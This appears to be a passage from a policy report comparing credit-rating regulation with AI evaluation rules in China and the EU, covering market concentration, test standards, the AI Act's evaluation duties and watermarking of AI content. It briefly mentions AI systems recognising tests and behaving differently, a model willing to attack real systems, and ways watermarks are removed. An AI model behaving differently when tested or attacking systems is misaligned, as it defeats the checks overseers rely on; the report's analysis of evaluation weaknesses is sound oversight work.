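### The EU reply: more agencies for each product

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) amended an earlier law on rating agencies, *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009). Like the US act, it discourages reliance on ratings. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must assess credit risk themselves and may not rely "solely or mechanistically" on a rating. Supervisors must also examine firms' contracts for references to ratings and, where appropriate, encourage the firms to reduce the effect of those references.

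The amended law set a goal of deleting all references to ratings for regulatory purposes from EU law by January 2020, but only if suitable alternatives were in place. EU capital rules for banks still use ratings, so the goal has not been met.

Three other provisions aim to increase the number of agencies involved:

| Provision | When it applies | What it requires | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
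| Rotation | An agency rates re-securitisations of assets from one originator | The agency stops rating new ones after four years, then waits as long as the expired contract lasted, up to four years | Does not apply if at least four agencies each rate more than 10% of the originator's outstanding rated re-securitisations, or to agencies with fewer than 50 staff or under €10 million in yearly ratings turnover |
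| Two ratings | An issuer seeks a rating for any securitisation | It appoints at least two agencies, which work independently of each other | The agencies may not share owners or directors in specified ways |
| Smaller agency | An issuer plans to appoint two or more agencies for any product | It considers at least one with no more than 10% of the market | It may decline if it documents the decision |

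The rotation rule covers very little. Lawmakers applied it only to re-securitisations, and a later EU law banned most new ones from 2019. The rule doesn't limit how long an agency can rate an ordinary company's bonds.

The two-rating rule is the closest to a diversity requirement, and it reduces the effect of shopping. In the earlier example, an issuer who had to publish the best two of three opinions would get an average grade one third too high instead of two thirds. But the rule's conditions for independence concern ownership, voting rights and board seats, and don't require the two agencies to use different models or data. Two agencies with the same view of house prices would satisfy the rule but fail the kind of analysis that the NRC asks for.

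### Did the three agencies lose ground?

Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a market split 80–10–10 scores much higher than one split into equal thirds. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

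*CRA Market Share Report* (2025), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, gives S&P 50.42% of rating agencies' 2024 turnover, Moody's 29.63% and Fitch 11.82%. Sixteen smaller agencies or groups share the rest. Squaring each share and adding the results gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of about 3,568, of which the smaller agencies contribute only 8. The market is therefore as concentrated as one with 2.8 equal firms (10,000 divided by 3,568). The shares in the previous edition give an index of 3,374.

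ESMA's *Technical advice on the feasibility of a network* (2013) gives the three agencies' combined turnover for the years before the 2013 reform. The SEC (2025) publishes US figures, which count outstanding ratings instead of turnover. Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* gives an older figure for asset-backed securities, which include mortgage securities.

| Market | Three agencies' earlier share | Three agencies' latest share | Latest HHI |
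|---|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover | 88% (2012) | 91.9% (2024) | 3,568 |
| US, all outstanding ratings | 98.8% (2007) | 94.2% (2023) | 3,670 |
| US, asset-backed securities | 91% (2012 report) | 67.2% (2023) | 2,168 |

The EU reform did not break up the market. According to Keogh, a manager at the rival agency DBRS, Fitch had almost 18% of EU revenue in 2012, so it has since lost about a third of its share. This comparison is rough because the set of registered agencies has changed and the United Kingdom has left the EU. The United Kingdom kept the duty to consider a smaller agency, and the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* puts the UK index at 2,843, slightly higher than a year earlier.

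US asset-backed securities are the exception. DBRS had 22.9% of outstanding ratings in that category in 2023, more than S&P. The SEC notes that DBRS's share rose partly because it moved ratings there from the government category, but also finds that DBRS and Kroll, another smaller agency, have won a meaningful share of some new business.

DBRS also does well in structured finance in Europe, where it has rated 19.5% of outstanding products while earning only 2% of all agencies' turnover. The two-rating rule may have helped by creating demand for a second opinion. But DBRS became a major competitor in the US without any such rule, so its share of European ratings is weak evidence that the rule worked.

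Estimates of concentration also depend on how it is measured. More than three quarters of outstanding US ratings are for government securities, where the three large agencies account for 98.9% of ratings. Open Banker, an opinion site, argues that counting ratings overstates competition, because an agency that rates every bond of one company counts as much as one that rates the same number of bonds from many companies. The concentration index also doesn't measure how similar the agencies' methods are. Five agencies with 20% each would score 2,000 even if they all used the same model of the housing market.

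### Competition and inflated grades

Even if the reforms had brought in more competitors, the ratings might not have improved. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P in corporate ratings. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher grades, which predicted default less well and matched bond yields less closely, as one would expect if issuers could threaten to take their business to Fitch.

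In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Han Xia (2014) found the opposite effect when the entrant was Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover the same companies. Issuers couldn't use Egan-Jones to bargain for better grades, and its ratings helped investors notice when S&P was slow to react.

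Together, these studies suggest that who hires the new evaluator matters more than the number of evaluators. Neither was a controlled experiment, and both concern companies rather than mortgage securities.

Having investors pay for ratings also creates a conflict of interest when regulation rewards high grades. An insurer that buys a private rating to reduce the capital it must hold wants a high rating as much as any issuer does. A study by US insurance regulators found that smaller agencies gave notably higher private ratings on average, according to Financial Times articles that Scope Ratings (2026) submitted to ESMA. The rating agency Kroll disputes this. Some smaller agencies may also specialise in borrowers whom the larger ones judge too cautiously, so a gap in grades does not prove inflation. Default records would settle the matter, but private ratings are hard for outsiders to check.

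SEC examiners have also found conflicts of interest at small agencies. At one, a senior employee with a sales role talked to an analyst about the need to change numerous ratings, and the agency then called an unscheduled committee meeting to change them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence ratings. Examiners also found that a medium-sized agency had failed to apply all its own methods to one borrower for about five years, although several committees had reviewed the rating.

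Rules against conflicts of interest can also keep small agencies small. The SEC forbids an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. In March 2026, it refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption. Egan-Jones complained that a small firm's income naturally depends on fewer clients. That is true, but it also means a single client could put more pressure on the firm. In August, the SEC refused to recognise the company's ratings of government and asset-backed securities because its application contained inaccurate information, according to *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026).

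### What carries over to AI evaluators

AI developers often pay for their own evaluations, as issuers pay for credit ratings, and there are few experienced evaluators. A law that accepted a certificate from any recognised evaluator would create demand for certificates regardless of how good the evaluations were. If developers could also commission several evaluations and publish only the most favourable, competition among evaluators could make the published results more flattering. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would be a simple protection.

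The 10% revenue limit would be very hard to copy. An evaluator with equal income from every client would need at least 11 clients to comply, and probably fewer than 11 developers of the most advanced models would pay for such work. A regulator could avoid the problem by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

The EU's rules on rating agencies' mistakes would transfer well to AI evaluators. An agency that discovers an error in its methods must immediately notify ESMA and every affected borrower. If the error affected any ratings, the agency must also publish it. It has to correct the method and review the affected ratings within six months. A similar duty would have covered Irregular's faulty test environment.

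Arrangers of mortgage securities knew the agencies' models and built pools that only just qualified for the grade they wanted, much as developers can tune a system to SWE-bench. EU law requires agencies to publish their methods, which lets outsiders find faults in them but also lets issuers study them. AI evaluation has a further difficulty, because an AI system, unlike a bond, can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently during the test.

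The comparison with AI evaluation is weakest on feedback, because rating agencies can check their predictions against many more outcomes. EU law requires agencies to validate their methods against historical experience, including by back-testing (checking past predictions against what happened). An agency that rates 10,000 bonds and expects 10 defaults a year will notice fairly quickly if there are 50. Suppose an AI evaluator approves ten models a year and believes that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling a catastrophe. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the evaluator has understated the risk tenfold, but there is still a 95% chance of no catastrophe in the first five years.

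The more common AI failures give evaluators feedback. For example, an evaluator can predict how often users will get past a filter, then compare the prediction with records from real use. For rare harms, it can count near misses or plant known defects, but these methods show only whether it catches failures that somebody has thought of.

The rating agencies failed even though they had decades of data on defaults. They had few records of the new mortgage products and none from a recent national fall in house prices. Back-tests on the available data would have looked reassuring until 2006. An AI evaluator whose methods have worked on every model so far could be in the same position when developers release a new kind of model.

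## Rules that prescribe how AI is tested: China's national standard and the EU AI Act

China's and the EU's AI rules cover how developers must test, in great detail in China and in general terms in the EU, but name no evaluator that everyone has to use. US financial rules did nearly the opposite, naming the agencies whose ratings counted and letting them choose their own methods.

Most of the AI failures described so far arose from voluntary choices in the market. The rules in this section require part of the testing, by law, to be the same for every developer, and the danger depends on which part. If developers had to use the same test questions, any errors in the answer key would affect all of them, whereas a shared list of risks would only cause them all to miss the risks it left out.

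### How a Chinese standard became part of registration

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, they require the company to assess its safety and register it with the authorities, a step called filing. Most public chatbots probably meet that condition. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) supplied the standard for this assessment. It is a technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. A provider checks its service against each requirement, or pays an outside firm to do so, and submits the report when it files.

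*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so a company that needs to file has a strong reason to follow it. Together, the standard and the Measures work much like a mandate. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, doubts that its stricter parts are enforceable while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

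### What a provider has to test

Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from subverting state power to promoting violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

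The provider builds a list of forbidden keywords and three banks of test questions. The first bank contains questions designed to draw out unsafe answers, the second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer, including ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Without the third bank, a model could pass by refusing every question about politics.

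| What the provider builds or measures | Minimum or limit | Status in 2024 | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords | Recommended | Appendix "for reference" |
| Questions that may draw out unsafe answers | At least 2,000 | Recommended | Appendix |
| Questions to refuse | At least 500 | Required | Appendix |
| Questions to answer | At least 500 | Recommended | Appendix |
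| Safe answers, from a sample of at least 1,000 questions | At least 90% | Required | 90% in the main text, sample size in the appendix |
| Refusals, from a sample of at least 300 questions to refuse | At least 95% | Required | Appendix |
| Refusals, from a sample of at least 300 questions to answer | At most 5% | Required | Appendix |

An answer counts as safe if it contains none of the 31 risks. The standard also bars providers from training on any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Human reviewers must find at least 96% of a random sample of 4,000 training items acceptable. The 2025 standard moved this figure to the appendix.

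In 2024, failing to meet a recommendation did not change the overall result of the assessment. A provider could apparently build a smaller question bank than recommended and still report full compliance, but the bank needed at least 1,000 questions because the provider had to draw a sample of that size. By 2025, the 90% rate was the only one of the table's seven figures still in the main text.

### Why the same pass rate can mean different things

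China's national standard sets the same threshold for every provider, but each provider writes its own questions, so a score of 90% on one question bank isn't necessarily equivalent to 90% on another.

Suppose two companies offer the same model, which answers 98% of easy questions safely but only half of the hard ones. If 10% of the first company's test questions are hard, the model scores 93.2% and passes. If 20% of the second company's are hard, it scores 88.4% and fails, even though the second company tested it better. Companies therefore have a reason to write easy questions, and nobody could detect this from the scores alone.

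The 90% pass rate also averages over very different harms. Each of the 14 commercial, personal and service-specific risks needs at least 20 questions, or 1% of a bank of 2,000. A model could fail every question on nine of these risks and still score 91% if it answered everything else safely. Separate pass rates for each group would prevent this, but the rate for the most serious harms would need to be well above 90%.

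Letting providers write their own questions has a large advantage, though, because a leaked question or a wrong answer key affects one company rather than the whole market. Providers should also update their question banks at least monthly and their keyword lists at least weekly, which makes it harder for a model to pass by memorising old questions. But the 2025 standard also suggests, as one measure for safer training, that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If a provider draws the questions for its formal assessment from the same bank, the model may be tested on questions already used to improve it.

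The variety of tests could also shrink without any change in the law. Small providers might buy the same ready-made question bank or hire the same testing firm as their competitors. They would then share a common test, even though the standard does not require one.

### Three ways of checking an answer

TC260 required every provider to measure its service's safe-answer rate in three ways: by human review, with keywords, and with a classification model (a program that sorts content into categories). The service had to reach 90% on each measure. The 2025 standard keeps human review and combines the other two into one technical check.

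This is a modest diversity requirement, similar to the earlier arrangement in which every system had to pass two different tools. A person may notice a threat that contains no forbidden word. But all the methods check for the same 31 risks, and a provider can use one keyword list to clean its training data, screen users' messages and grade the model's answers. If the list lacks a new slang word for a banned subject, the word gets past all three steps. The classification model may have the same gap, particularly if the provider trained it on examples that the keyword list had found.

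The 2024 document also required a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model to choose one that had already been filed. This protected users from unexamined models, but it also steered small companies towards a shorter list of suppliers, which could concentrate risk. The main requirements of the 2025 standard do not repeat this rule, though the authorities may still apply it when a company files.

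### Risks that are not on the list

In 2024, TC260 told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It provided no test questions or pass rate for these risks. Questions about weapons might fall under national security or terrorism, but none of the 31 risks clearly covers a model that copies itself. The main requirements of the 2025 standard omit the instruction.

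The list also concerns what a model writes rather than what an agent does. A model that was willing to attack real systems, as Mythos 5 was, could score 100% on questions about unsafe content. Companies that relied on this standard alone would all miss the problem, though China may deal with agents in other rules.

Companies that have to follow the standard helped write it. The drafting organisations in 2025 included Baidu, Huawei's and Alibaba's cloud businesses, and DeepSeek, along with universities and government bodies. The companies' experience probably made the requirements more practical, but it also means the standard could easily omit a risk that none of them had met in their own products.

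### Refusals, omissions and what caused them

The refusal tests also have a gap. When a user asks about a sensitive historical event, a chatbot could give a polite answer about the period that leaves the event out. It would probably pass both tests, because it has not refused and its answer may contain none of the 31 risks. If many providers do this, people who check one chatbot's answer against another's will get the same omission from both and may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

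Researchers can look for such patterns by asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions in both Chinese and English, then recording which models refuse and which facts each answer omits. But if Chinese models omit the same facts more often, the standard is only one possible cause. China's content laws are much older than the standard, Chinese companies train on text from the same censored internet, and some build on each other's open models.

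Comparing versions of one chatbot from before and after February 2024 would help only a little, because the Interim Measures had applied since August 2023 and TC260 had published a draft that October, so companies had time to prepare. A better test might compare a company's public chatbot with the downloadable version of the same model. If only the public chatbot refuses, the refusals are more likely to come from filters the company added to the service than from the model's training data. The company could still have added those filters to comply with the older laws.

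### "Standardised" and "state of the art"

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rule has no question banks or pass rates. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

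The two requirements in the quoted phrase can conflict. A method becomes standard after many people have used it and agreed on the details, and by then researchers may have found a better one. SWE-bench Verified could reasonably have met both requirements in 2024, but by late 2026 it was standard and no longer state of the art.

The Act leaves the details to two other kinds of document, which have different legal effects.

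| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts, in a process that the Commission's AI Office organises and that developers, researchers and civil society can join | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| What a developer gains by following it | A recognised way to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists | A presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers |
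| What a developer must do otherwise | Show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means | The same |

A presumption of conformity means that the regulator assumes a developer who followed the standard has complied with the law, unless someone shows otherwise. A developer who used a different method has to persuade the Commission that the method was good enough.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

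The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which sets out how developers should meet Article 55.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks from their models. For each risk, they choose suitable evaluations, which can include question sets, tasks for agents, adversarial testing and studies of whether a model makes people better at something dangerous. They also do some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted, which helps guard against gaps in a common list. The main requirements of China's standard include nothing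 similar.

The chapter requires an evaluation's results to be valid within the test, hold outside it, and be repeatable. Testers also need enough time, computing power and access to the model, and must make a serious effort to bring out its full abilities. Two developers can meet these quality standards with completely different questions.

Signatories can also set different thresholds, since each defines its own levels of risk and decides in advance which ones it will accept. The AI Office can challenge a choice, but there is no equivalent of China's 90% threshold. One developer might therefore release a model that another would hold back, even if both models got the same test results.

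Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. Developers can choose which qualified evaluator to hire, but few firms have the necessary expertise and security. Several developers may well end up with the same one, as they did with Irregular before this duty was enforceable. Under one of the chapter's two exceptions, a developer who searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

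Under the other exception, a model doesn't need a new external evaluation for a risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been properly assessed. The developer has to show that the model's scores on short, up-to-date benchmarks are no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible differences. The developer also must not know of any change in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

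Reusing an earlier evaluation saves a lot of work, since developers release small updates frequently. But it makes the first evaluation a shared component. If a developer releases four more models that rely on it, a defect that the original evaluators missed can end up in all five. Whether there is another full evaluation then depends on the results of the short benchmarks. A benchmark that understates ability, as SWE-bench did when its tests rejected correct answers, could hide an improvement that should have led to a full evaluation.

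If a signatory can show that another method makes a model at least as safe and is more efficient, the chapter also treats that method as an advance in the state of the art that others might adopt.

### How a presumption can become a habit

A developer deciding whether to replace a standard test with a better one has to consider legal risk as well as the science. The highest fine under these rules is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company with turnover of €10 billion. If using the unfamiliar test added a 5% chance of that fine, the expected cost would be €15 million, which could easily exceed the cost of the evaluation. The Commission would probably ask for more information or for changes before it fined anyone, so the real figure should be lower, but the company's lawyers would still prefer the standard test.

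A careful company would run both tests, but one under pressure to release its model might run only the test that carries the presumption. If all its competitors did the same, the standard would produce a monoculture even though it forbids no alternatives. The presumption covers only the duties that a standard addresses, so developers would still have to assess other risks. They would, however, be strongly tempted to treat meeting the standard as enough.

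China's 2024 document had a milder version of this incentive. A provider could use other measures if it proved them equally effective. It then had to mark the requirement "does not conform", attach its explanation, and change its overall result from "fully met" to "partially met". The provider therefore reported a worse result even though its alternative was equally good. A separate category for proven alternatives would be easy to add.

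### Where the EU stood in December 2026

The EU's problem so far has been late standards rather than rigid ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the delay as one reason companies found compliance harder than expected. The standards cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, not the general-purpose models that Article 55 covers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties for most high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028. These dates will not move if the standards are late again, so a company could have to comply without a standard to follow.

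No harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models appears to exist yet. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes that as of December 2026 developers can comply either by signing the Code or by covering the same matters by other means. While those are the options, no developer has a presumption of conformity for the evaluation duty, and the incentive to copy a single method is weaker than the Act was designed to create. Developers may still copy one another, since several of the largest have signed the Code.

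Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines. According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The answers to its requests should show the AI Office how all the developers test their models, which no developer knows. If it asks which evaluators and benchmarks they use, it could also find out how many rely on the same ones.

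The Commission has little capacity to run its own tests. The unit with the new powers had 36 staff shortly before those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and some of them presumably work on documents and legal questions rather than testing. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

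The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run evaluations on its behalf. The Commission has so few staff that it will probably need them. It should avoid hiring a firm that has already tested the same model for the developer, or one that plans to use the same software and benchmarks as the earlier tests.

### The case for common methods, and the worry about fixing them too early

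*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) argued for EU evaluation standards while experts were still drafting the Code. This working paper by researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, and the think tank Interface had not yet been formally peer reviewed. It points out that small changes to the wording of benchmark questions can substantially change a model's results. Even with identical wording, scores on one science benchmark varied noticeably over ten runs. If one developer reports its best run and another reports an average, a regulator can't tell which model is more capable. A standard could fix the number of runs and require developers to report the uncertainty in their scores, without choosing any of the questions.

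A common method can also stop developers from testing the wrong thing. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users removing its safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this cheaply by training it a little further, so the tests revealed little about the risk after release. A rule that developers must test open models with the safeguards removed would apply equally to every developer and still let them choose their tests.

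Legal certainty matters most to small developers. A large company can pay lawyers to argue that its own method is adequate, while a small one may prefer a written procedure it knows the regulator will accept. Standards can therefore help small companies compete, even though they make testing more uniform.

Paskov and colleagues also want evaluations to be portable, so that a regulator or an outside firm can run a developer's test on its own computers with little extra work. They mention Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running evaluations. Portability makes a developer's claims easier to check, but it also encourages everyone to use the same software. Repeating an evaluation in that software can catch a dishonest report or a lucky run, but not an error in how the software scores answers.

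They worry most that standards could become fixed too early. They warn that standards for such a young field could do more harm than good if nobody keeps adapting them, because models gain abilities suddenly and benchmark questions leak into training data. They propose a permanent group of independent researchers to maintain EU evaluation standards, inside one of the expert bodies the AI Act has already created. This would probably be faster than sending every change through the usual standards process. The group would need broad membership, because everyone who used its standards would share its blind spots.

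China's experience supports part of this worry. AI agents improved greatly in the twenty months between the 2024 document and the date the national standard took effect, yet the list of 31 risks and the pass rates stayed the same. The questions can change every month, but only within those categories.

### What each regime makes uniform

| Part of the testing | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Uniform: 31 | Partly uniform: four for everyone who signs the Code, plus any others the developer identifies |
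| Test items | Each provider writes its own | Each developer chooses its own |
| Method | Largely uniform: question banks, random samples, human and technical checks | Common quality criteria; the developer chooses the methods |
| Threshold | Uniform: 90% safe answers, with refusal rates for reference | Each developer sets its own |
| Evaluator | The provider or an outside firm | The developer and, with exceptions, an independent firm; the Commission can also test |

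Neither China's national standard nor the EU AI Act prescribes the test items or names an evaluator. For now, companies can end up using the same test items or evaluator only through their own choices, as happened with the benchmark SWE-bench and the evaluator Irregular.

China's uniform threshold is less informative than it appears, because the questions differ so much between providers. Chinese authorities could make scores comparable by adding a small common set of secret questions to each provider's own bank. If a provider scored 97% on its own questions and 80% on the secret ones, its bank would probably be too easy. A fault in the secret set would affect every provider, but a disagreement with the providers' own results could help reveal it.

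The EU has the opposite problem, because it sets common aims and quality criteria but provides no easy way to rank the models. The most useful rules to standardise first would be those that make results easier to compare without narrowing what developers look for, such as how many runs to report and whether to switch the safeguards off. A harmonised standard that also fixed the benchmarks would make comparison even easier, but the presumption of conformity would then give every developer a reason to run no other tests.

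## Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content: a required component in several layers

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies to build a safety component into their AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns how they test models. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or altered. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. AI that only assists with standard editing is exempt.

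"Interoperable" means, roughly, that different companies' marks and detectors work together. The easiest way to achieve that is for every company to use the same mark, but then a fault in it would affect all their content.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* confirms the later date. A separate duty requires people and companies that publish deepfakes to label them visibly.

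### Metadata, watermarks and logs

Metadata is information stored alongside the content of a file, such as the date and camera model in a photo. A provider can record in the metadata that AI made an image, then add a digital signature with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The best-known open standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its labels are called Content Credentials.

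Signed metadata can carry a lot of detail, but it is easily lost. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and some apps discard metadata when users upload a picture. Anyone who steals the signing key can also sign false records.

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as changes to an image's pixels that are too small for people to notice. OpenAI, which adds both metadata and watermarks to its images, says watermarks can survive screenshots better but carry less information.

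Text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to affect the choice of words. In one simple design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens. If g of the n tokens are favoured, it calculates

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Suppose 65% of the tokens in a marked text are favoured. With 200 tokens, z is about 4.2, and only about 1 in 75,000 unmarked texts would score as high. With 40 tokens, z is 1.9, and about 1 in 25 unmarked texts would. A detector therefore has to miss many short marked texts or wrongly flag many unmarked ones.

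Factual answers are also harder to watermark because the model has less freedom in choosing words, according to Google documentation summarised by i-SCOOP.

Logging means that the provider keeps a record of what its system produced and checks submitted content against that record. For images and sound, the provider can store a fingerprint, a short description that still matches after small changes. Logging works even if the content carries no mark. It fails if the provider has deleted the record or the content has changed too much, and it raises privacy concerns because the provider must store what its users made.

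People who want to deceive can attack any of these methods. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, reports that people already offer tools that they say can remove one widely used watermark.

### Two layers, with exceptions

The Act does not specify which of these methods to use. A voluntary Code of Practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models and published on 10 June 2026, provides the details (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that the Commission judged the Code adequate in July but added that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in another way and may face greater scrutiny (Garina, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of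 Practice, Explained*, 2026). As with a harmonised standard, companies can choose another method, but the extra burden of showing compliance gives them a reason to follow the Code.

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires at least two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, for images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs. It says no single technique yet meets all four requirements of Article 50(2). A company may use a single technique if it can prove that it works at least as well as the two layers. Logging and fingerprinting are optional and never enough on their own.

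Plain text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata. The Code acknowledges that text watermarks may be less reliable and lets companies limit access to the detector to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers. Very short text needs no watermark. The weakest watermark is therefore the most likely to lack a second layer. A log could provide that layer. According to Mondaq, the first draft of the Code, from December 2025, suggested logging for cases where neither metadata nor a watermark was reliable.

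The first draft already called for several layers, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Draft Code Of Practice On AI Labelling And Transparency*. The larger changes came after Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues published the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* for comment in March 2026.

| Subject | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
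|---|---|---|
| Marks on images, audio and video | Signed metadata, an invisible watermark, and a second watermark that anyone can read and that identifies the right detector | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark; a public "signpost" to the detector is one option |
| Finding a detector | Companies help build a shared repository and a common detection interface | Each company chooses at least one of four solutions by 2 February 2027 |
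| Marks and detectors from outside suppliers | Only from suppliers that have joined the Code and demonstrated compliance | From any supplier, but the company remains responsible |
| Accuracy | Measured by metrics such as false-positive and false-negative rates | Measured by "relevant metrics", such as the error rate |
| Confidence in a detection result | Shown to users where feasible | No requirement to show it |
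| Watermarks that companies can renew, revoke or replace | Encouraged | Not mentioned |

The last change could matter a lot if many companies share a watermark. A company can replace a faulty filter in its own product, but it can't replace a faulty watermark in images its users have already posted. The final Code requires any new detector to recognise older marks. But if someone learned to forge the old mark, the detector would have to keep accepting forgeries or stop recognising millions of genuine marks.

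### Do the two layers fail for different reasons?

The two-layer rule requires diversity within each piece of content. It calls for two methods that work differently, metadata and watermarks, rather than just two suppliers. A screenshot removes the metadata but usually not the watermark. If the watermark detector is out of service, the metadata in an untouched file is still readable.

Repeated editing and compression can remove an AI image's metadata and also damage its watermark. Suppose 60% of the copies of AI images online have lost their metadata, and a detector misses the watermark in 10% of all copies. If these failures were independent, 6% of copies would have no detectable mark. If the detector instead misses the watermark in 15% of copies without metadata and 2.5% of the others, it still misses 10% overall, but 9% of copies have no detectable mark. Metadata then reduces the share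 of undetected copies by only one percentage point, from 10% to 9%.

Both layers also fail if the provider's software skips the marking step, or if the content comes from a system that never adds marks. Logs would help with a skipped step if the provider recorded the output separately. Of the three methods, logging depends least on what happens to a file after it leaves the provider. The Code makes logging optional, which is bad for resilience, but the loss of privacy is a fair reason for doing so.

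Linking the layers can make them more useful but less independent. The heise online article *Finally uniform AI labeling* explains that an identifier in a watermark could be used to restore lost metadata. But if a detector mistakenly found such an identifier in a genuine photo, it could retrieve someone else's record, and the two layers would appear to confirm each other.

The Code judges quality across all the layers together. This is sensible in one respect, because users care whether they can detect AI content, not which mark makes it detectable. But a company with an excellent watermark could do well on the combined test even if its metadata hardly ever survives. Companies should therefore report how often each layer fails and how often both fail together.

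### One watermark or several?

The Code requires companies to adopt established standards or best practices for metadata. It doesn't name one, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria. In effect, companies must therefore use a single standard, though several companies can build tools for it.

No comparable standard exists for watermarks, but companies have begun to converge voluntarily on Google's SynthID. Massin (2026), Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can use a single detector to check images, video and audio from Google and several of these partners.

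It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the law. OpenAI adopted both C2PA and SynthID for images before the duty applied (The Next Web, *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*), but it knew the duty was coming. The law's influence is clearer for text, because OpenAI says it extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026 to comply with the AI Act.

If every company used C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark, each image would have two different layers, but every company would rely on the same two. If SynthID worked badly on a certain type of image, Google and OpenAI would share that weakness.

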